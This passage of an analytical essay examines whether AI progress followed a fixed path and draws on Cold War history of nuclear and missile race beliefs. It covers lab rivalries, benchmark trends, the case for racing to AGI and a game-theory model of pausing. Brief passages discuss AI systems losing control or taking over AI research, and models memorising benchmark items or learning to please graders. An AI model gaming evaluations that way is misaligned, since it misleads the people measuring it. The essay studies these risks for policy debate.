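If early success attracts money and people, a field should explore fewer alternatives over time. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) tested this in *A narrowing of AI research?*, using AI papers posted to a public archive by August 2020. They used an algorithm to sort the papers into several hundred topics, then measured how evenly the papers covered the topics and how different the topics were from one another.

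The variety of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017, although the number of papers kept growing quickly. Papers involving companies covered a narrower range than the rest, even in samples of equal size. Companies concentrated on language, images, online recommendations and making GPUs run faster, while universities did more work on health, law and ethics, and older methods. Some famous American universities, such as MIT and Stanford, were among the institutions with the narrowest research, though the estimates for single institutions are imprecise.

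Klinger and colleagues explain the pattern by path dependence. Researchers gain most from using the same technique as everyone else, because it comes with software, chips and trained colleagues. Those who continue to work on an alternative don't receive the full benefit of that work. Klinger and colleagues cite nuclear reactors as a precedent, because early military demand led the industry to adopt the light-water design even though it was less suitable for civilian use.

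The evidence for lock-in is moderate. The variety of AI research stopped growing but did not clearly fall, and researchers may have crowded into neural networks because they worked. Counting topics can't distinguish this from lock-in. With steadier funding, the alternatives would be more mature today, but nothing in the data suggests that one of them would have overtaken neural networks.

### The transformer, OpenAI and ChatGPT

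Most accounts of how AI reached its present form include three decisions. In June 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper by eight Google researchers, introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Earlier language models mostly read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer processes all the words at once, relating each to the others, so GPUs can do much of the work in parallel. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the design a year later.

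Google could have kept the transformer secret. Klinger and colleagues suggest that technology companies published so much because they had data and computers that readers lacked, wanted to attract researchers, and mostly competed in neighbouring markets. If Google had not published, someone else would probably have put the pieces together within a year or two, perhaps in a slightly different form. Researchers in Montreal had introduced the main component, attention, in 2014, and a Facebook team published a translation model that handled words in parallel a month before Google's paper.

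Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015, partly because they feared that Google would control advanced AI. OpenAI later took an unusual risk by spending much of its money on making one kind of model bigger. GPT-3, released in 2020, was more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2, released the year before. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had shown in 2017 that a network's errors fall predictably as the network and its training data grow, so others could have made the same bet. Google had the chips and the staff but less reason to hurry. Without OpenAI, very large language models would probably have arrived one to three years later, most likely from Google. OpenAI had a greater effect on who leads the field than on when these models arrived, because its former staff founded Anthropic in 2021.

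OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The model was closely related to ones the company already sold to developers, but anyone could use ChatGPT for free by typing ordinary sentences. Within two months it had an estimated 100 million users. At least two rivals could have released something similar first. Google was testing a chatbot internally. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research before offering it to the public.

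This is unusually direct evidence of contingency, because companies in similar positions made different choices in the same year. Without ChatGPT, some other chatbot would probably have become popular within a year or so, since OpenAI had already trained the more capable GPT-4. The decision to release ChatGPT barely changed what models could do in 2022, but it changed how soon investors and rivals rushed into AI.

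The total delay would be less than the sum of the delays in these three alternative histories. Chips would have kept improving, so latecomers could have trained larger models right away and made up some of the lost time. Different decisions at all three points would perhaps have put AI two to four years behind where it is now. Truman's decision brought the hydrogen bomb forward by about the same amount of time.

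### Rivals a few weeks apart

The best evidence for a fixed path is how quickly AI companies match one another. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table uses its scores to show how long another company took to match some record-setting models.

| Record-setting model | Released | First rival to match its score | Days later |
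|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 14 March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 130 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 216 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 |

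The scores are uncertain by two or three points, so the exact number of days means little. A model from Elon Musk's company xAI came within 0.2 points of o3 after 84 days. But the general picture is clear, and it held in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Epoch gave it a record score of 174, and by 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The models differ in their strengths, though. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that an earlier OpenAI model beat Anthropic's on mathematics and lost to it on software.

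Companies in other countries are somewhat further behind. The best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the numbers that make up the model so anyone can download and run it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

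The size of the gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months when the questions were public and eight to ten months when they were secret. A developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate for new tasks.

### Shared papers, staff and chips

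A frontier model takes longer than 23 days to build, so Google and OpenAI must have been developing theirs at the same time. Neither model depended on the other, but the two companies might not have reached the same point if each had worked alone, because rival AI companies have much more in common than Soviet and American weapons designers did. They start from the same published research, including the transformer, and hire one another's staff. Most of them train on Nvidia's chips, and even Google, which designs its own, uses some of the same manufacturers as Nvidia.

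AI companies also copy one another. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. It said it had trained them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, but it hid their reasoning from users. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a comparable model four months later and explained its method. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, describes DeepSeek's release as a very quick change of direction, and the later Kimi K3 as a scaling up of known methods. Learning that a method works can help rivals a great deal, as it may have helped Soviet designers after the American hydrogen bomb test of 1952. OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models.

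Companies believe that know-how leaks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

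A three-month gap is good evidence that if one leading company stopped today, the others would reach its next result within months. Like the gap between the first two atomic bombs, it is little evidence of how long the result would have taken if the leader had never existed, and no evidence of how long it would take if all the leading companies slowed down together.

The gap also hides how uncertain any one company's path is. In July 2024, Meta's best model was one point behind the record on Epoch's index. In April 2025, its new model was about 12 points behind, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate. Hardly anybody watching only the record would have noticed, because other companies kept raising it.

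### Trends that bend

The smoothness of AI progress charts, often cited by people who think the path is fixed, comes partly from how analysts draw them. Epoch fits its trend only to models that set a record, so a company that fails drops out of the chart.

The rate at which the record rises has also changed. According to Epoch AI, the record rose by 6 points a year among ordinary language models and has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Projecting the faster trend to mid-November 2026 gives a score of about 168, with a 90 percent chance that the next record falls between 164 and 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, about five months ahead of the trend.

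METR's time horizons show a similar change. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software. METR (2026) reported that its original data, published in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, and doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by ten. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. At the old rate it would have reached roughly seven hours by November 2026, but METR found up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

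The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for such uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, while a plausible error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The horizons depend on the test procedure, as the published accuracy of missiles does, but the finding that progress sped up is fairly solid.

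Forecasters who extended the old trend had trouble keeping up with progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, a model appeared with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The November figure of 27 hours was close to her original guess, though METR had changed the tasks by then.

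The pace of progress doubled because companies adopted a new training method, which would not be expected of a law of nature. This suggests that the trends measure what companies are doing, and that different methods would have produced a different curve. A determinist can reply that reasoning models were the obvious next step, and cite the quick response of OpenAI's rivals as proof. The determinist is probably right that the change would have come anyway. But if OpenAI had not gone first, it might have come six months or a year later, and every chart would now show less progress.

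AI itself may be changing the trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 18 months, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the gain probably came from AI doing AI research. If so, a company with better private models could begin to widen its lead over the rest, and which company comes first would matter more than it has so far.

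### Spending to meet the forecast

Moore's law lasted partly because firms planned around it. AI companies plan around forecasts in a similar way, ordering chips and electricity years ahead. In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI extended the trends in compute, power and data to 2030 and judged that the obstacles to further growth could probably be overcome. Investors who accept such forecasts fund the compute that helps make them come true. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold each year.

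A made-up example shows how much of a trend investor confidence could explain. Suppose that each doubling of compute adds two points to a model's score and that better methods add another six points a year. A company that quadruples its compute every year gains ten points a year. If investors lose confidence and its compute grows by only 50% a year, it gains about seven. In this example, confidence accounts for about three of the ten points. The true loss would be larger, since researchers also need compute to discover better methods.

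Under Moore's law, chip makers published a common timetable and tried to keep to it, whereas nobody in AI set out to gain 14 points a year. AI progress also more than doubled in speed, which would not have happened if everyone had been trying to hit a target. The forecast in AI therefore seems to be self-fulfilling mainly for spending, and much less for results.

Spending alone did not guarantee progress. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then. It scored 138 on Epoch's index, five points below the reasoning model o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Companies then kept the record rising by putting more of their money into training models to reason. The trend therefore depended both on companies believing they would find another method that worked and on their finding one.

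### What the tests reward

Companies improve AI on tasks they can measure, rather than in general. The easiest tasks to measure are those a computer can mark. For example, it can check whether a program passes its tests or a sum is right. Reinforcement learning needs millions of these results, so it works best on code and mathematics.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, and all three lean heavily on programming and mathematics. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that companies had not been training their models for such conditions, but adds that it had little early data for this measure, so it could have missed an acceleration.

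SWE-bench Verified shows how a benchmark can lose its value once companies aim at it. It asks a model to repair 500 real faults from open-source software projects, and each repair is checked with the project's tests. For about a year and a half, it was the score companies quoted when they released a model for programmers. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark no longer measured much, because models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct repairs. The models had become much better at programming, but the last few points of the score had come to reflect memorization and the quirks of the tests.

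Models do less well on work without a clear right answer. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standard they apply to people. The leading models scored 65 percent on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that neither of the two new record-holders met that standard. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

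*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's results are evidence of a chasm but not necessarily of a growing one, since Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on the hard-to-score tasks too. Designing a useful test is also much harder than most office work, so a model's failure at it is weak evidence of how models do on ordinary tasks without a clear answer.

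Once companies had chosen reinforcement learning, AI was almost certain to become excellent at programming before it became excellent at judging research plans. Programming pays well, the people who build the models work at software companies, and code can be checked automatically. Even a company with quite different aims would have found it hard to start with a different ability.

The size of the lag is less fixed. Missile designers improved accuracy by paying for test ranges that could measure it, and AI developers or governments could pay for ways to measure good judgement. Teachers, doctors and editors already judge open-ended work, and developers hire experts to grade models' answers. But human graders are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. A model can also learn to please them without doing better work. Whoever pays for better grading will influence which abilities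 come next, and so far most of the money has come from companies that sell help with programming.

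## Beliefs about a race, from the missile gap to AI

AI companies now match one another's best models within months, and many people call this a race. A race narrative is the stronger claim that a rival is rushing towards a decisive technology, so slowing down means losing. It combines four claims that people can check separately.

1. The rival is running. It wants the technology and is making a serious effort to get it.
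2. The prize is decisive, so whoever has it can dominate everyone who doesn't.
3. The lead is what counts, because coming second is little better than having nothing.
4. Slowing down gives the prize away.

The fourth claim depends on the other three. A country can safely slow down if its rival has stopped, or if being second is enough to deter an attack. The United States has twice acted on the belief that it was in a nuclear race, first with Germany and then with the Soviet Union, and both times the rival was doing far less than Americans thought.

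### The German bomb

Physicists had good reasons to fear a German atomic bomb. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered fission in Berlin, Werner Heisenberg had stayed in Germany, and the German army began paying for uranium research in 1939. That August Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The same fear led Frisch and Peierls to write their memorandum. Nobody outside Germany could see what its laboratories were doing, and the Allies might have lost the war if they guessed wrong.

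The German project never got beyond small experiments. Early in 1942 the army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the work. In June Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take years, and Speer agreed to modest funding for a reactor. The Americans began building their bomb factories the following winter, so they spent nearly all of their 2 billion dollars on the race after Germany had dropped out.

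General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a mission called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out how far the Germans had got toward an atomic bomb. British intelligence had largely concluded by early 1944 that they were not working on a large scale, but Groves wanted proof. In Strasbourg in late 1944, the mission's scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of one of Werner Heisenberg's closest colleagues and saw that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. In April 1945 the mission found Heisenberg's last reactor, uranium cubes hanging in heavy water in a cellar cut into a cliff. It had never sustained a chain reaction, whereas Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago had done so in December 1942.

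This news did not slow the Manhattan Project. Goudsmit recalled telling an American officer it was wonderful that the United States would not have to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos around the end of 1944 because the Germans had given up on building a bomb, and he is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. J. Robert Oppenheimer later testified that the laboratory never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered.

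By December 1944 the Manhattan Project's target was Japan, and the war there gave the government a real reason to continue. In May 1943 the committee overseeing the project had already discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet, partly because the Germans would learn more than the Japanese from a bomb that failed to explode. The German threat explains why the project began much better than why it continued. Stopping then would not have helped Germany, but the belief in a race had already led the government to pay for factories and a workforce that could serve another purpose.

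### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence agencies tried to estimate how many intercontinental missiles it would soon have. They had almost no evidence of missiles in the field, so they estimated what Soviet industry could produce if the government gave missiles top priority. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these estimates by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

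The table sets the agencies' joint estimates beside the number of launchers the Soviet Union had.

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles, around 1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | about 500, between mid-1960 and mid-1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 |
| August 1960 | 50, 150 or 200, depending on the agency |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| True number | 4 |

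The August 1960 estimate is the most revealing, because the agencies had the same evidence but disagreed. The Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles, gave the highest figure. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for that money, gave the lowest, and the CIA was in between. Even the lowest figure was more than ten times too high.

Photographs from the first spy satellites, which began returning film in August 1960, showed that the missile gap was in the United States' favour. The R-7 was so big and so slow to fuel that the Soviet government had put only four into service and was waiting for a better missile. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced that the United States had dozens of intercontinental missiles and nearly a hundred more on submarines.

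Some Americans had believed that even a modest Soviet lead could be decisive, because a surprise attack might destroy the American bombers on the ground. A force of several hundred missiles would have made that a serious worry, but four missiles could not have destroyed the bombers.

The United States continued its missile build-up even after correcting the mistaken estimate of a Soviet lead that had helped to justify it. It deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and officials later explained that Congress and the Air Force would not have accepted a much smaller number. In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones, though historians disagree about how much this mattered to him. Partly in response to the American build-up, the Soviet Union then built intercontinental missiles in large numbers and overtook the United States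 around 1970.

### Action and reaction

Robert McNamara, defence secretary since 1961, gave his account of these events in a speech in San Francisco on 18 September 1967. He said that in 1961 the United States had no evidence that the Soviet Union planned a large missile force, but had to insure itself against one. He said it would have built fewer missiles with better information. The Soviet Union then responded to the American missiles, and McNamara called this an "action-reaction phenomenon" that fuels an arms race.

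The process can happen without aggression on either side. Missiles take years to build, so each government plans for what its rival might have by then and adds a margin for safety. Suppose two countries that only want to avoid falling behind start with 100 missiles each, and in each round both build up to 1.5 times what the other has. After three rounds they have about 338 each.

McNamara also warned of a "mad momentum" in the development of nuclear weapons. He then announced that the United States would build a limited missile defence, which he had long opposed, and justified it as protection against China. Congress, the armed services and President Johnson's worries about the coming election had all pushed him towards it.

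The strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the theory in 1974. He showed that for most of the 1960s, American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers had been too low, whereas the missile-gap forecasts had been too high, and that American spending on strategic forces had been falling. The Soviet build-up also continued after the United States stopped adding land-based missiles in 1967. Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, complained that the Soviets built whether the Americans built or cut. Wohlstetter's figures are good evidence against a constant upward spiral. They are weaker evidence against McNamara's account of 1961, when the United States did build up its forces to counter Soviet missiles that did not exist.

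Rivalry within a country was enough to produce some weapons. In the 1950s the Air Force developed a medium-range missile called Thor while the Army developed a very similar one called Jupiter, because neither service would leave the job to the other. The government deployed both, 60 Thors in Britain and 45 Jupiters in Italy and Turkey. In the 1970s Soviet leaders also deployed two competing missiles from rival design bureaux. The Air Force's turn to counterforce also owed a good deal to its rivalry with the Navy.

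The foreign rival was more than an excuse, since Americans' fear of the Soviet Union was why the military budget was large. The services competed for shares of that budget, and the one that described the most alarming threat had the best claim to the money, so people who wanted a weapon for their own reasons had an interest in spreading a race narrative, whether or not they believed it.

### The case for racing to advanced AI

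A country can compete in AI without racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that a country races when its main aim in AI development is to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. Such a country avoids rules that would slow its own companies and tries to slow its rivals. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to get AGI first.

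Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for this in June 2024. He expected AI to take over AI research, which would then go so fast that a lead of a few months could be decisive. The leader could develop weapons that overcome even a nuclear deterrent. He also argued that a country well ahead could slow down at the dangerous moment and use part of its lead to make AI safe. It could then offer the losers a deal in which they accept limits on AI and share its benefits. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this family of views the dominance doctrine and point out that it assumes the winner can keep control of its AI.

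Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries about both China and AI itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he called on companies to improve their models more slowly. But he thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects linked to the Communist Party. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reason, which is that those projects would take risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and if they succeeded they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

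American officials concluded more simply that the United States had to stay ahead. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had already said in June that the biggest risk for the United States in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). The day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who he said were raising things that would not happen (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The same day, Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, ruled out a moratorium because "China will overlap us" (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026).

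In one respect these officials have better evidence than Kennedy had in 1960. Chinese companies publish models that anyone can test, and the best of them are months behind the leading American models. So China is "running" in the sense of building powerful AI.

### What China is running towards

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, has examined the claim that China is trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that he found neither Chinese public statements nor the evidence on investment supports it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote his conclusion that the narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

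Other evidence also casts doubt on the idea that China and the United States are racing for a decisive weapon. A government in such a race would hide its best work, as the United States did with the atomic bomb from 1942. But Chinese companies give away the weights of their strongest models, and researchers still move between companies and countries. The American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China.

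None of this rules out a secret project. A historian who relied on Soviet public statements in 1975 would have wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons programme. Some Chinese executives also talk openly about superintelligence. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced in 2025 a plan to reach it. The evidence against a Chinese race to superintelligence is therefore fairly good for the government's declared policy up to 2025, but weaker for what Chinese leaders might decide next. Ó hÉigeartaigh grants that AI could at some point make a lead permanent.

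Rendall and colleagues add that technology companies do much of the lobbying for the race narrative, and they compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. The Air Force's 1960 estimates are a good example. But an estimate made out of self-interest can still be accurate. The Army and Navy had an equally selfish reason for their low figure that year, which was the closest to the truth.

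*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who thought that Amodei and the American officials opposing him on slowing down AI both wanted to hold China back. One of them, Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". A foreign ministry spokesman said that fear-mongering and vicious competition served no one's interests.

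A state newspaper is poor evidence of what the Chinese government privately intends. But the suspicion is easy to explain, because Amodei asked for a slowdown and for tighter controls on chip exports to China in the same essay. An American can see the controls as protecting the lead that makes a slowdown safe, but from Beijing the proposal looks like a plan to slow China more than the United States.

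### What a lead is worth

The second and third claims in the race narrative are harder to test because nobody has yet had a decisive lead in AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for the sake of argument that a country with very advanced AI could dominate one with today's AI, but they doubt that it could dominate a country only slightly behind. If capability rises in many small steps, a country at step 30 might overwhelm one at step 15 but have little advantage over one at step 29. They also think a large lead would be hard to keep. Companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined foreign intelligence service, and a government that feared defeat could sabotage its rival's data centres.

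The main objection to this is Aschenbrenner's point that a small lead could suddenly grow once AI takes over AI research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such a take-off would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would have the advantage. That gives countries a reason to fear winning the race as well as losing it, but it does not show that the runner-up would be safe after a take-off.

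Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what the lead is supposed to be in. A country can be ahead in models and behind in robots, factories or trained engineers, and a better model cannot build drones without them. He also argues that Amodei contradicts himself in his essay by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. Amodei could fairly answer that these are two separate dangers, either of which would be bad enough.

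Rendall and colleagues sort the dangers of racing into three: the other side may win, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of AI. A government that expects to lose might attack before its rival's advantage becomes permanent. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims, so a crisis there could prompt such an attack. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

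Aschenbrenner answered that the leader could use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed the United States would want to. President Trump's response to Amodei's call for a slowdown supports their objection. Although the heads of two other American companies had backed the call, Trump said the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way. Leaders who believe the lead is what matters will find it very hard to give up any of it for safety.

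The fourth claim depends on how much a country slows down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that the concrete rules most safety advocates ask for would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. On those figures, competition with China is a weak argument against requiring tests or reports, though it is a much stronger argument against a long pause by one country. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but measurements of China's lag range from about three to ten months. If he is right that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, they cannot get the time he wants without China's agreement.

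### What senators heard

Race narratives matter most when they change what legislators think they can do. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) sorted into themes 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She found three ideas that technology industry witnesses kept repeating and senators accepted: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must stay ahead for the sake of American values.

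William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Two witnesses at the hearing where he said this, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter asking for a pause.

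Leach's study is good evidence that senators held these beliefs and weaker evidence that the industry gave them the idea. Booker spoke about the genie at the first hearing in May 2023, four months before Dally did. Blumenthal believed AI was inevitable but still supported regulation, and in September 2023 he and a Republican colleague proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most powerful models. The belief did, however, lead him to stop considering a pause.

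She also notices that industry witnesses described AI as both unstoppable and so fragile that regulation could stall it. They could defend both claims by arguing that somebody will certainly build AI, but who builds it first is still open. This defence works only if the race narrative is true, because otherwise it matters much less who comes first.

Executives also make similar claims without being asked by legislators. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compared essays published in late 2024 by Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He found that both present AGI as the next stage of history and the writer's own company as the one to bring it about safely. He studied only two essays and did not measure whether readers believed them.

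### When both countries would rather stop

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both stopped, but each does better by continuing, no matter what the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows that this description holds only if the danger of losing control is small enough.

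Roussel and colleagues model two countries that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. Racing makes a country more likely to win, but the winner may lose control of the AI, which would harm both countries. They set the chance of losing control at 15 percent, based on surveys of AI researchers, and ask how bad that would have to be for a country to prefer a pause.

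The table uses a simplified version of their model and varies the chance instead. It makes these assumptions:

- Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 0.
- If either country loses control, both get −4.
- Two countries that make the same choice have an equal chance of winning.
- A country that races while the other pauses wins 80 percent of the time.

Each number is one country's average result.

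| Chance that a racer who wins loses control | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.28 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 15% | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.28 | −0.18 | Do what the rival does |
| 30% | 0.50 | −0.40 | −0.76 | −0.85 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

A country that races alone wins 80 percent of the time. If a win has a 15 percent chance of yielding −4 and otherwise yields 1, it is worth 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−4) = 0.25 on average. Racing alone therefore yields an average of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, well below the 0.50 the country gets if both countries pause.

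At 5 percent the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would prefer a joint pause (0.50) to a joint race (0.28), but each gains by racing whatever the other does, so they race. Once the chance passes 7.5 percent, a country no longer gains by racing against one that has paused, so each does best to match the other. Above about 23 percent, pausing is best even if the rival races, because a second racer would mostly add to the danger.

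In the middle range, each country's best choice depends on what it believes about the other. At 15 percent, a country should pause if it thinks there is more than about a 26 percent chance that its rival will pause too. At 10 percent, it needs to be about 63 percent sure. A race narrative lowers that confidence, and a government that is certain its rival is racing will race too, even though both would rather stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear this self-fulfilling prophecy, but they decline to say whether a country should race against a rival that will race no matter what.

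The value of the prize matters as well. If a country that loses safely still gets half of what the winner gets, the two thresholds fall from 7.5 and 23 percent to about 4 and 13 percent. In the original model, where the chance of losing control stays at 15 percent and the loser gets nothing, equal rivals no longer want to race while the other pauses once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. They prefer to pause whatever the other does only once it is about nine times as bad.

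Roussel and colleagues also find a case that supports the American officials. When one country is well ahead, the leader may prefer to pause while the country behind keeps racing, because racing is its only realistic chance of catching up. The leader's restraint would then not be enough to stop the race. The model also assumes that the countries choose only once, that pausing removes all the danger, and that each country acts like a single person, with no elections or companies. A real pause would be riskier than the model's and harder to keep.

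Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries have set up since 2023. President Trump's remarks are evidence against this. Someone who thinks the harms in those warnings won't happen is in the top row of the table or above it, where racing is the right choice whatever China does. Trump's disagreement with Amodei is mainly about the danger of AI, since both want the United States to stay ahead.

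Governments may also judge a rival's AI to be more dangerous than their own. Suppose a government thinks its own companies have a 2 percent chance of losing control and its rival's have a 30 percent chance. If the rival races, the government's average payoff is −0.15 from racing and −0.76 from pausing, so it will race hard to keep the side it considers reckless from winning. If the rival also thinks its own companies are the safer ones, each government will believe that going faster reduces the danger.

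## The attempts to slow and steer AI development in 2026

In 2026 the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of the world's most capable AI models, and several company heads called for pacing, all without waiting for China to agree first. Pacing means deliberately running frontier AI research and development below its maximum speed.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they held back | For how long |
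|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | US Commerce Department | Anthropic's two most advanced models | 19 days |
| 18 August (announced) | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| 28 September (reported) | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good, though GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |
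| 30 November (announced) | Anthropic | The start of its next large training run | At least six weeks, until January |

### What the government and the companies did

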